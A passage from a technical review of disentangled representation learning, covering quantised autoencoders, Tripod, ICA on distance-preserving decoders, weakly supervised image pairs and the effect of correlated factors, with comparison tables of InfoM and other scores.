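Another dataset had 124 simulations of turbulent flow around wings of four thicknesses, at angles of up to 30°, where the flow separates from the wing. The angle was still easy to recover, with an $R^2$ between 0.88 and 0.94, but the $R^2$ for thickness was only 0.13 to 0.29. Tognaccini and colleagues note that thickness changes the flow relatively little. A code can therefore be similar in every run and still represent one factor poorly.

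### Did disentanglement help with later tasks?

Researchers had hoped that disentangled codes would let later models learn from fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict each factor from the code, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled images. They measured sample efficiency as the accuracy with 100 images divided by the accuracy with 10,000.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency across all the datasets. The clearest exception was Shapes3D, where a classifier made of decision trees was more efficient on codes with a higher DCI disentanglement score or MIG. Accuracy tended to rise with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites datasets and, to some degree, on Shapes3D. But some of these scores may partly measure how much information the code contains, so the higher accuracy may not come from separating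 the factors.

The efficiency measure, which divides accuracy with 100 images by accuracy with 10,000, can also be misleading. A code that gives 30% accuracy with 100 images and 32% with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.94, while a much better code with 60% and 90% has only 0.67. Some AnnealedVAE models looked efficient for this reason. Few of the models were well disentangled, and predicting factors one at a time doesn't require a disentangled code. Locatello and colleagues caution against generalising from their negative result.

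Disentanglement seems more useful for tasks that depend on how the code is organised. Locatello and colleagues cite one study in which it helped models learn visual reasoning puzzles from fewer examples, and another in which it reduced unfairness in predictions. Duan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.8 between UDR and fairness. They also found that a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate with the code that scored highest on UDR than with the one that scored lowest.

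### New combinations of familiar factors

Many researchers expected disentangled codes to let a model handle new combinations of familiar features. For example, a model that had seen red discs everywhere, but blue discs only on the left, should be able to handle a blue disc on the right. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported an early success with handwritten digits, in which a VAE variant could reconstruct combinations left out of its training data, such as thick sevens. However, the experiment didn't compare codes with different degrees of disentanglement, so an entangled code might have done just as well.

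Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and Shapes3D, leaving out some of the images in one of three ways:

- **One combination of all the factors.** For example, the models never saw small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain angles.
- **Every image with a certain combination of two factors.** For example, the models never saw squares on the right, but they saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
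- **Part of one factor's range.** For example, the models never saw any shape on the right.

All the models could reconstruct the missing images in the easiest case, but none could in the other two. The degree of disentanglement affected only the kind of error. When the missing image showed a square on the right, models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with more disentangled codes drew a similar shape that had appeared there in training.

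None of these codes was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder directly on the true factor values. This decoder failed in the same cases.

They then made the task itself depend on combining factors. A model received two images and an instruction, such as to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. The table gives a disentanglement score out of 1 and the reconstruction error, measured as negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better:

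| Left out of training | Disentanglement | Error on training images | Error on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A combination of two factors | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Part of one factor's range | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

Only the second case is a fair test of recombination, because a model can't combine values it has never seen. The 2023 thesis *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* likewise found that unseen factor values hurt later predictions however disentangled the code was. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) found that classifiers using the codes to identify unseen combinations of shape and size also did poorly, often no better than chance, although they were accurate on randomly chosen test images.

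In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues looked for the source of the failure. They trained models with very disentangled codes on the two-image task and examined where the encoder placed the combinations missing from training. It tended to give them codes close to those of combinations it had seen. Encoders trained with labels to output the true factor values made similar errors. The earlier experiment had tested a decoder by itself, so either half of an autoencoder can apparently fail independently.

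The models did succeed with some pairs of factors. In Shapes3D, they could combine a floor colour and a wall colour that had never occurred together, and in MPI3D they could do the same with an object's shape and a background colour. These factors affect different pixels, so the network can learn each one separately. Shape and position affect the same pixels, so the network has to learn how they determine the image together.

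However, shared pixels can't be the whole explanation. A model with the decoder from *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, trained only on circles outside a central region, correctly encoded circles inside it, even though a circle's horizontal and vertical positions jointly determine its pixels. The same type of model failed when Montero and colleagues trained it on two shapes and left out only the squares in that region.

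## What works better than a penalty on dependence?

Latents can be independent and still mix the factors, so a penalty on dependence can't rule out mixing. Researchers have since got better results by restricting the code or the decoder in other ways, or by giving the model a little information about the factors. Most results below are scores on Shapes3D, MPI3D, Falcor3D and Isaac3D for InfoM, a measure of modularity.

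### A few allowed values per latent

The quantised-latent autoencoder, which Hsu and colleagues introduced alongside InfoM, is a plain autoencoder with no encoder noise and no prior. It makes two changes. Each latent can take only a few values, and training applies unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks all the network's weights slightly towards zero at every step. Training works as follows:

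1. Give each latent its own list of ten allowed values, initially spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.
2. Encode an image as one number per latent.
3. Replace each number with the nearest allowed value for that latent. For example, 0.20 becomes 0.17.
4. Decode the result and compute the reconstruction error.
5. Adjust the encoder, the decoder and the allowed values, and apply the weight decay.

Rounding normally blocks the training signal, because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the rounded value the same. Hsu and colleagues therefore ignore the rounding when they compute how the encoder should change. One term in the objective pulls each allowed value towards the encoder outputs that round to it, and another pulls those outputs towards the value. Both terms have a weight of only 0.01, so the allowed values can still move during training.

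The disc shows why a grid of values might favour the right axes. Suppose it has ten evenly spaced positions and ten evenly spaced colours, and each latent can take ten values. The separate code fits this grid, but the sum-and-difference code doesn't, because it needs 19 values per latent. A code that assigns the 100 discs to the 100 grid points at random also fits, but it needs a complicated decoder, which weight decay discourages. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest mapping from the grid to the images is close to the true one.

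This can't be the full explanation. Their models had twice as many latents as factors, so on Shapes3D there were $10^{12}$ possible codes for 480,000 images. A shortage of codes could not have forced the models to separate the factors. Hsu and colleagues say they don't understand why the method works as well as it does.

The quantised model's InfoM averaged 0.76 over the four datasets, compared with 0.40 for a plain autoencoder, 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.58 for β-TCVAE. Its score ranged from 0.95 on Shapes3D to 0.61 on the photographs in MPI3D. The comparison included only models with nearly perfect reconstructions, so the quantised model did not gain modularity by blurring its images. It scored lower than β-TCVAE on compactness, 0.50 against 0.59, because it often spread a factor over several latents.

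Hsu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Average InfoM |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.76 |
| Each latent replaced by a vector from a shared list | 0.69 |
| One list of allowed values for all latents | 0.68 |
| No weight decay | 0.63 |

Quantisation made a larger difference than weight decay. The quantised autoencoder scored 0.63 without weight decay, while the plain autoencoder scored 0.40 even though Hsu and colleagues had tuned its weight decay too. Quantisation also helped outside autoencoders, raising the average InfoM of a version of InfoGAN from 0.50 to 0.63.

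Hsu and colleagues worry that the method may suit the test datasets too well, since their factors also take only a few values each. The method needs several latents to represent a factor with more than ten values, such as the 40 positions of each robot joint in MPI3D. They call for test datasets with continuous factors.

### Adding other restrictions

*Tripod* (2024) combines quantisation with two penalties. It fixes the allowed values at 12 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1, so it no longer needs the two terms that adjusted them. The first penalty is on total correlation, which measures how dependent the latents are. Because the encoder adds no noise, the method estimates total correlation by placing a small bell curve around each code in a batch.

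The second penalty discourages latents from interacting in the decoder. Let $H_{ij}$ be the rate at which the effect of latent $i$ on the activity of one unit in the decoder changes with latent $j$, and let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of latent $i$ over the batch. The penalty is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}(H_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j}(H_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^2}.$$

An earlier version, designed for generative adversarial networks, used only the sum of $H_{ij}^2$ for different latents. An autoencoder could lower that sum by stretching its latents or by shrinking the activity of the decoder's units. Multiplying by the standard deviations removes the benefit of stretching, and dividing by the total removes the benefit of shrinking. The penalty favours latents that interact less, but it can't always reach zero, even when the latents match the true factors. For example, moving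 a red disc changes the pixels at its edge differently from moving a blue one, so position and colour interact even in a perfect code.

Tripod's average InfoM was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the quantised autoencoder and 0.62 for β-TCVAE in the same tests. Combining the original versions of its three techniques also gave 0.68, so the improvement depended on Tripod's modifications to them. Removing the penalty on dependence (total correlation) lowered Tripod's score the least, to 0.73. Removing the penalty on interactions lowered it to 0.70, and raising the number of allowed values from 12 to 144 lowered it to 0.56. The penalty on interactions slowed training the most, making each step take about 2.5 times as long.

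Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, combined quantisation with the penalty on dependence alone. They objected to giving every latent a list of the same length because factors can differ in how many values they take. Shapes3D, for example, has 4 shapes but 15 orientations. Their model, FactorQVAE, shares one list among all latents and picks values from it at random, with nearer values more likely. It estimates total correlation with a discriminator, as FactorVAE does.

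Adding the penalty raised InfoM from 0.69 to 0.84 on Shapes3D and from 0.51 to 0.68 on Isaac3D, but only from 0.31 to 0.33 on MPI3D. The effect was different in a second model, whose encoder directly outputs a probability for each allowed value. There, the penalty raised InfoM from 0.60 to 0.86 on Isaac3D but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.49 on Shapes3D.

### A decoder that preserves distances

Training a plain autoencoder doesn't favor any one set of axes, but it may still determine the code up to a rotation. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, March 2026) proved that this is approximately true if the decoder roughly preserves distances. Linear ICA can then find the rotation. In 2021, Horan, Richardson and Weiss had already proposed combining linear ICA with a decoder that preserves distances exactly.

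Suppose two training runs produce autoencoders with the same outputs, and both decoders preserve distances exactly. A small step in the first code changes the image by the same distance, which corresponds to an equally long step in the second code. The map from one code to the other therefore preserves lengths everywhere, so it can only consist of rotations, reflections and shifts.

Real decoders stretch some steps and shrink others. If they do so by a factor of at most $1+L$, the two codes can differ, after the best rotation, by at most an amount proportional to

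$$\sqrt{2L+L^2}.$$

The square root is about 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%, so even a slightly imperfect decoder weakens the guarantee considerably.

This result concerns only whether different runs agree, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. Structural identifiability, meaning that the code matches the true factors, also requires the factors to be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder to reconstruct the images perfectly, and the true renderer to be smooth, invertible and roughly distance-preserving. Requiring the renderer to roughly preserve distances is stricter than requiring each factor to change the image in a direction orthogonal to the others, because it also limits how much the size of the change can vary.

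A white square moving across a black background meets the condition because a step of a given length always changes the same number of pixels. If the square's size varies too, the condition holds only approximately, because moving a larger square changes more pixels. When one square is four times as wide as another, the same step produces twice the distance between images. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distance assumptions are hard to test directly.

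They tested the predicted link between distortion and agreement by training pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and varying how far the decoders could distort distances. With less distortion, the codes from different runs matched more closely after a rotation, even though the reconstructions were worse.

The disentanglement test followed Hsu and colleagues' protocol, using plain autoencoders and varying only the weight decay. Applying ICA to the latent codes after training raised the average InfoM from 0.39 to 0.65. The gain was large on Shapes3D (0.34 to 0.79) but almost absent on MPI3D (0.42 to 0.44). Earlier work suggests that weight decay helps decoders preserve distances, which may also partly explain why the quantised autoencoder benefits from it.

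Nelson and colleagues describe these results as state of the art, but their main comparison leaves out models with quantised latents. An appendix lists these models with the scores that Hsu and colleagues reported. The quantised autoencoder beat ICA on all four datasets, though only slightly on Falcor3D. ICA's advantage is simplicity, because it can be applied to an autoencoder that someone else has trained.

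### Cell microscopy

Nelson and colleagues used this advantage on OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder for microscope images of stained cells. It was trained to fill in hidden parts of each image. Biologists use such images to see whether switching off a gene changes the cells. But the images also differ between plates, the trays that hold the cells, for technical reasons such as the microscope used.

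The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish altered cells from untreated ones and tested them on plates that they had left out of training. They measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random altered sample a higher score than a random untreated one. Before ICA, they whitened the code, which makes the latents uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. As a check, they also replaced the ICA rotation with a random one. These are the results for three of the six genes:

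| Gene | Original code | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

ICA gave the best result for all six genes, although whitening alone accounted for more than half of each improvement. The random rotation did worse than ICA, so the choice of axes mattered. The classifiers were made of decision trees, which split the data on one latent at a time and so work better when single latents carry useful information. The experiment is evidence that ICA helps on real data, but it doesn't test whether each latent carries one concept.

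### The scores side by side

The table gives InfoM for the main methods on each dataset. Baykal and colleagues did not use Falcor3D.

| Tested by | Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| | β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
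| | quantised autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Nelson and colleagues | plain autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| | plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| *Tripod* | β-TCVAE | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| | quantised autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| | Tripod | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Baykal and colleagues | β-VAE | 0.62 | 0.39 | – | 0.49 | – |
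| | quantised autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.31 | – | 0.52 | – |
| | FactorQVAE | 0.84 | 0.33 | – | 0.68 | – |

Scores for the same method differ widely between papers. On MPI3D, the quantised autoencoder scored 0.61, 0.52 and 0.31 in three papers that used different network architectures, and in the third it did worse than β-VAE. Tripod's average of 0.78 can therefore fairly be compared with the 0.68 from the same tests, but not with the 0.76 that Hsu and colleagues reported.

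The headline scores also depend on labels. None of these models used labels in its training objective, but Hsu and colleagues used the scores to tune each method separately for each dataset. They tuned the strength of either the method's main penalty or its weight decay. *Tripod* followed a similar procedure and also reported each training run's results from the point where its InfoM was highest. Nelson and colleagues call this kind of selection supervised, and used it themselves to show what each method can do at its best.

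Someone with unlabelled images should expect lower scores. The ablation gives some idea of how much lower, because it removed weight decay, the setting that Hsu and colleagues tuned for the quantised autoencoder. Without it, the autoencoder's average was 0.63, still slightly above the 0.59 of a tuned β-VAE. *Tripod* suggests choosing the number of allowed values without labels by starting with too few and adding more until the reconstructions stop improving. This would work only if the true factors are close to the shortest possible description of the images.

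### Features that repeat between runs

Another way to avoid labels is to judge a method by whether it finds the same latents in every training run. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, did this for normalising flows with a penalty on non-orthogonal Jacobian columns. Cunningham, Cobb and Jha introduced this penalty to flows in 2022 but tested it only on low-dimensional synthetic data. Like them, Galperin and Köthe compute the length of only one randomly chosen column per image and scale up its logarithm, which gives the right answer on average. Training takes only about 2.5 times as long as for a plain flow, so they could apply the penalty to photographs of faces, mostly at 28 by 28 pixels.

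To compare two runs, they checked whether each latent changed the images in the same direction in both. On average, 121 latents matched between runs, compared with about 16 for the best VAE variant and none for a plain flow. The VAEs had only 32 latents each, so they could not have reached 121, but at least half of their latents failed to match. Some of the matching latents had a recognisable meaning, such as head pose or gaze direction. Others resembled wave patterns in one part of the image.

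The penalty made the latents far more reproducible, but it did not consistently bring them closer to the labelled factors. On Shapes3D, the flow scored higher than β-TCVAE on DCI disentanglement (0.52 vs. 0.42) but lower on MIG (0.15 vs. 0.31). On dSprites, its best DCI score was lower than β-TCVAE's (0.19 vs. 0.25).

### Pairs of images

A model can also learn from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. For example, between two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, some joints will have moved, but the background and most other things will have stayed the same. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) showed that such pairs can identify the factors even if nobody records which ones changed.

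Suppose the two discs in each pair differ either in position or in colour, but never both. Exactly one latent then changes within each pair in the separate code, but both change in the sum-and-difference code, which a model that allows only one change therefore can't use.

The general theorem assumes that the factors are continuous and independent, and that a known, fixed number of them change in each pair. It also requires that, for each factor, there is some chance that it is the only factor that stays constant in both of two randomly drawn pairs. With unlimited data, every model that fits the pairs under these assumptions is disentangled.

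In practice, the number of changes is unknown, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it during training. Their method modifies the β-VAE:

1. Encode both images, and for each latent $i$ compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\delta_i$ between the encoder's two distributions.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence.
3. Treat every latent below the threshold as unchanged, and replace its two distributions with their average.
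4. Decode both images and train on the usual β-VAE objective.

If the divergences are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.51 and only the last latent counts as changed. Averaging gives each unchanged latent a single value for the pair, so any difference between the images has to go into the remaining latents. The rule can overlook a small change that occurs alongside a large one. With divergences of 0.02, 0.05, 0.9 and 3.0, it would treat the third latent as unchanged even if its factor had changed.

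Locatello and colleagues trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, including the photographs in MPI3D. They report that image pairs were enough to learn disentangled codes reliably and to select models without labels. Reliability and model selection without labels had both been problems in the large study of unpaired images. The codes were also useful for fairness, abstract reasoning and predictions on data that differed from the training set.

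If someone does know what the images in a pair have in common, the model's guarantees depend on the kind of pair, according to *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019). Training on pairs of discs with the same colour guarantees that the colour stays constant as long as the colour latent does, but changing that latent may also move the disc. Training on pairs that differ only in colour guarantees that the colour latent affects only the colour, but other latents may affect the colour too. Full disentanglement requires both properties.

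### A few labels

Researchers can use labels for a small share of the images to choose between trained models, or include them directly in the training objective. Locatello found that as little as 0.01% was enough, which would be fewer than 100 images on dSprites. Hsu and colleagues computed their scores on 10,000 labelled images, so anyone with enough labels to repeat that kind of tuning could use some of them for training instead.

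Concept whitening needs only examples of each concept, not a full set of factor values for each image. Rudin and colleagues describe it in their review as a way to make a layer of an image classifier easier to interpret. It first whitens the layer's activity, as Nelson and colleagues did with the cell images. Rotating a whitened code leaves it whitened, so the method can choose the rotation that gives examples of each concept high values along that concept's axis. Unlike ICA, which chooses its rotation from the shape of the data, concept whitening relies on a person to supply the concepts.

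The axes of a whitened code are always uncorrelated. If most of the red discs in a dataset are on the left, position and colour are correlated, so no rotation of the code can make one axis equal to position and another equal to colour.

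## What happens when factors are correlated in the data?

Most of the results so far come from datasets whose factors vary independently. In the real world, factors are often correlated. For example, tall people tend to have long feet, cows usually stand on grass, and most bananas are yellow.

Correlation causes trouble even for the definition of modularity. If most of the red discs are on the left, a latent that stores only the colour also helps predict the position, so it carries information about two factors. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, replace the usual requirement with a conditional one. If latent $z_j$ is meant to encode factor $v_i$, it should give no further information about the other factors, $v_{-i}$, once we know $v_i$:

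$$I(z_j;v_{-i}\mid v_i)=0.$$

The colour latent meets this requirement because it has the same value for all discs of the same colour. A latent that stores $p+h$ doesn't, because it still varies with position among those discs.

### Why a penalty on dependence favours mixing

Suppose that the disc's position $p$ and colour $h$ are jointly Gaussian, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The code that stores them separately has a total correlation of 0.51 nats. In the sum-and-difference code, the latents have a covariance of

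$$\mathrm{Var}(p)-\mathrm{Var}(h)=0,$$

and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. Their total correlation is zero. A β-TCVAE with β = 6 therefore penalises the separate code by about 3.1 nats per image and the mixed code not at all. With independent factors, the two codes would have tied.

An ordinary VAE has a similar preference because its prior treats the latents as independent. With a separate code, the model assigns the same probability to red discs on the right as to red discs on the left, although the data contain few on the right. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the factors are dependent, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of the images only if its code is entangled. In the proof, the loss in average log-likelihood equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence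 from the true distribution of the factors to the one the model implies. A disentangled code implies independent factors, so the loss is at least the factors' total correlation, which is 0.51 nats per image for these discs.

Träuble and colleagues argue that a model should separate factors that are correlated in its data rather than learn the correlations, because the correlations may be different where the model is used, users may want to change one factor by itself, and a fair decision may require ignoring a sensitive attribute that is correlated with a relevant one.

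### The experiments with added correlations

The proof concerns the best possible likelihood, but a real VAE has other biases, such as its diagonal posterior, that might still favour the right axes. To find out, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on versions of Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. They scaled the two factors to the same range, from 0 to 1, and drew their values with probability proportional to

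$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v_1-v_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.2, two equal values are about 270,000 times as likely as two opposite extremes.

Of these models, 2,880 used the six unsupervised methods from the large study by Locatello and colleagues. To measure how entangled two factors were, the researchers took a table of tree-based importances, as in DCI, and treated each entry as the strength of a link between a factor and a latent. They then removed links from weakest to strongest until no path connected the two factors. The score is the strength of the link whose removal separated them, so a higher score means more entanglement.

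| Dataset | Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | object size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites | orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | the two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Correlation greatly reduced disentanglement on Shapes3D but had much less effect on the other two datasets, perhaps because the models separated the factors in those datasets poorly to begin with. At σ = 0.7, the effect was small on all three datasets.

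The best Shapes3D model at σ = 0.2 learned something close to a sum-and-difference code. One latent changed size and orientation together, along the line of the correlation, and another captured the small deviations from that line. The model separated the remaining factors well, so averaging a disentanglement score over all factors could easily hide the problem.

This model could also reconstruct large objects at small angles, a combination that almost never occurred in its training data. The codes for these images extended the slanted grid formed by the codes for the training images. Montero and colleagues got worse results when they left combinations out of the training data, but the detailed analysis here covers only one model.

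### Repair with a few labels

Since the information was still in the code, Träuble and colleagues could correct the axes after training:

1. Label a small number of images with the values of the two correlated factors.
2. Use these labels to find the two latents that matter most for predicting the factors.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts both factors from the two latents.
4. Replace the latents with the predictions.

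With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. This removed about 70% of the excess entanglement at σ = 0.2, the stronger correlation, and almost all of it at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels lowered the first score only slightly further, to 0.15, and left the second at 0.10.

The linear repair fails if more than two latents encode the correlated factors, or if the two latents that encode them also encode other factors. It also fails for factors without a natural order, such as object colour. Replacing the regression with a small neural network reduced the entanglement further in these cases.

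Training on pairs of images with Locatello and colleagues' method from the previous section worked even better. The images in each pair differed in one factor, and the researchers chose the changes so that the pairs had the same correlation as the rest of the data. Many of the resulting models had a perfect DCI disentanglement score.

### Requiring a full range instead of independence

Simon and colleagues' second proposition allows correlated factors as long as every combination of their values can occur. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, had already turned a similar requirement into a training penalty, HFS. For each pair of latents, HFS takes every combination of their values in a batch and measures how far each combination is from the nearest code that occurs. The penalty is the sum of the largest distance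 for each pair.

If position and colour fill a square, the separate code has almost no penalty, however unevenly the discs are distributed within the square. The sum-and-difference code turns the square into a diamond, so the combinations at the corners of the surrounding box are missing and the penalty is high.

In the hardest test on Shapes3D, one factor was correlated with all the others. The median DCI disentanglement score of a β-VAE was 0.38, compared with 0.71 without correlation. With the HFS penalty, the scores were 0.64 with correlation and 0.91 without. On dSprites, the penalty raised the score under the same kind of correlation only from 0.11 to 0.16. Roth and colleagues also found that increasing β made the codes less disentangled when the training factors were correlated, as one would expect from the argument about independence.

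### When does saving energy separate the factors?

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when a simple kind of autoencoder, with two constraints borrowed from the brain, gives each latent a single factor. Its latents, which they call neurons, can't be negative, because a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times, and the network should use as little energy as possible.

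The autoencoder is linear and receives the factors themselves instead of images. With $v$ for the list of factors,

$$z=W_{\text{in}}v+b_{\text{in}},\qquad v=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}},\qquad z\geq 0.$$

The network has more neurons than factors and must reconstruct the factors perfectly. Among networks that do so, the best one minimises the average squared activity plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights.

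Take two uncorrelated factors, $p$ and $h$, with a mean of 0 and a range from −1 to 1. A mixed neuron computes $p+h+b$, where the bias $b$ has to be large enough to keep the activity from becoming negative. Its average squared activity is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathrm{Var}(h)+b^2.$$

Two pure neurons, $p+b'$ and $h+b''$, together use

$$\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathrm{Var}(h)+b'^2+b''^2.$$

The variances cancel, so only the squared biases matter. If every combination occurs, $p+h$ can be as low as −2. The mixed neuron then needs a bias of 2, which gives a squared bias of 4. The pure neurons each need a bias of 1, so their squared biases add up to only 2.

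If we cut all four corners off the square of combinations so that $p+h$ never falls below −1.2, each factor can still reach −1 by itself, so the penalty for the pure neurons is still 2. The mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, so its penalty is lower, at 1.44. A complete code also needs a second mixed neuron, such as one for $p-h$, and the same comparison applies to it. The factors are still uncorrelated, so mixing has the lower penalty because of the missing corners. This holds as long as the lowest value of $p+h$ is above $-\sqrt{2}$, or about −1.41.

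The general condition compares every possible mixed neuron with the pure neurons that could replace it. Let $\bar v_j^{(i)}$ be the value of factor $j$ in data point $i$, minus the factor's mean, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that factor in the mixed neuron. The best autoencoder gives each neuron at most one factor if and only if

$$\Big(\min_i\sum_j w_j\bar v_j^{(i)}\Big)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}w_jw_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_j,v_k)\;>\;\sum_j\Big(w_j\min_i\bar v_j^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

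for all weights that mix at least two factors. The first term is the squared bias of the mixed neuron, the second is the energy that correlation adds or saves, and the right-hand side is the cost of the pure biases. The formula assumes that each factor's minimum is no further from its mean than its maximum. If a factor doesn't satisfy this, one reverses its sign.

Put geometrically, the factors separate if the smallest convex shape around the data encloses an ellipse defined by the covariances and minima. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which just fits inside the full square. The cut creates edges that pass within 0.85 of the centre, so the circle no longer fits.

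Correlation does not cause mixing if all the corners remain in the data. Suppose that $p$ and $h$ are each either −1 or 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Combinations with opposite signs make up only 5% of the data. The neuron for $p-h$ benefits most from the correlation, but it still needs a bias of 2, so the left-hand side is 4 − 1.8 = 2.2, compared with 2 for the pure neurons.

The result depends on perfect reconstruction, which makes rare combinations as important as common ones. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, very rare combinations had no effect on the best autoencoder. So in a real dataset, a few images with rare combinations may not be enough to keep the factors separate.

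### Cutting corners in nonlinear networks

To test whether the theory holds for nonlinear networks, Dorrell and colleagues made the factors dependent by removing combinations of values from the corners of their joint range, removing them from the middle, or adding correlation while keeping the corners. They compared datasets with the same degree of statistical dependence. They measured modularity with a version of InfoM that counts only the information a latent gives about a factor when all the other factors are known, so correlation between factors doesn't lower the score by itself.

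They used three tasks:

- **Locating a pixel.** A network with 25 hidden units saw a 9-by-9 image with one lit pixel, and reported which of nine regions contained it and where in the region it was.
- **Reconstructing factors.** A nonlinear autoencoder with six latents received three factors directly.
- **Reconstructing images.** A quantised autoencoder with 12 latents learned from 12,288 Isaac3D images that varied in six factors.

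In all three, removing corner combinations caused more mixing than adding the same amount of dependence within a rectangular range. The pixel network still separated the factors when one corner combination was missing, but mixed them when more were missing. Without the energy penalties and the constraint against negative activity, it mixed the factors even when they were independent.

The image experiment departs furthest from the theory's assumptions, because the quantised autoencoder doesn't penalise activity or forbid negative latents. It does have strong weight decay and only a few allowed values per latent, which the researchers regard as similar constraints. The experiment's agreement with the theory suggests that corners also matter outside the linear model, but the exact threshold may not apply there.

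Another of their simulations shows how correlation can distort a test's results. A network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded only one of them. When the analysis left out one object, the neurons that encoded it appeared to mix the other two. An unlabelled factor in real images could make a pure latent look entangled in the same way.

### What independence costs when the labels are known

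If every factor is labeled, the latents can be aligned with the labels directly, but correlation between factors still forces a choice between aligning each latent closely with its label and removing other correlations. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, studied linear transformations that pair each latent with one label. They measured alignment as the sum of the correlations within the pairs, and proved that this sum can only stay the same or fall if the latents must also be uncorrelated with one another. The sum is lower still, or at best equal, if each latent must be uncorrelated with every label except its own. It is the same in all three cases if, for example, the labels are uncorrelated.

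Suppose that a code with two latents contains two labels perfectly, and that the labels have a correlation of 0.8. Their formulas then give these correlations:

| Requirement | Latent with its own label | Latent with the other label | Between the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Independent latents | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Each latent exclusive to one label | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

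Making the colour latent uncorrelated with position requires subtracting everything about the colour that position predicts, which leaves a poor measure of colour. The code in the first row, which copies the labels, satisfies Almudévar and Ortega's conditional definition, since its latents are correlated only because the labels are.

Łazęcka and Szczurek observed the same trade-off in simulations, in the codes of three large image models and in molecular data from 150 breast cancer patients. In the simulations, DCI disentanglement and completeness improved as the researchers relaxed the independence requirement, whereas SAP scores were higher for independent latents. This may be because SAP measures the gap between how well the best and second-best latents predict a factor. If we measure prediction by squared correlation, that gap is 0.36 in the first row of the table and 0.60 in the second,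 although the first row matches the labels perfectly.

### Modelling the dependence

Causal representation learning aims to recover the factors together with the causal relationships between them. Imagine a red lamp at the left edge of the scene, so that the disc looks redder as it moves left. Its colour is then

$$h=g(p)+n,$$

where $g$ describes the effect of the lamp and $n$ is whatever else affects the colour, such as the paint. A causal model can allow $p$ and $h$ to be dependent and require only $p$ and $n$ to be independent. In general, it writes the distribution of the factors as

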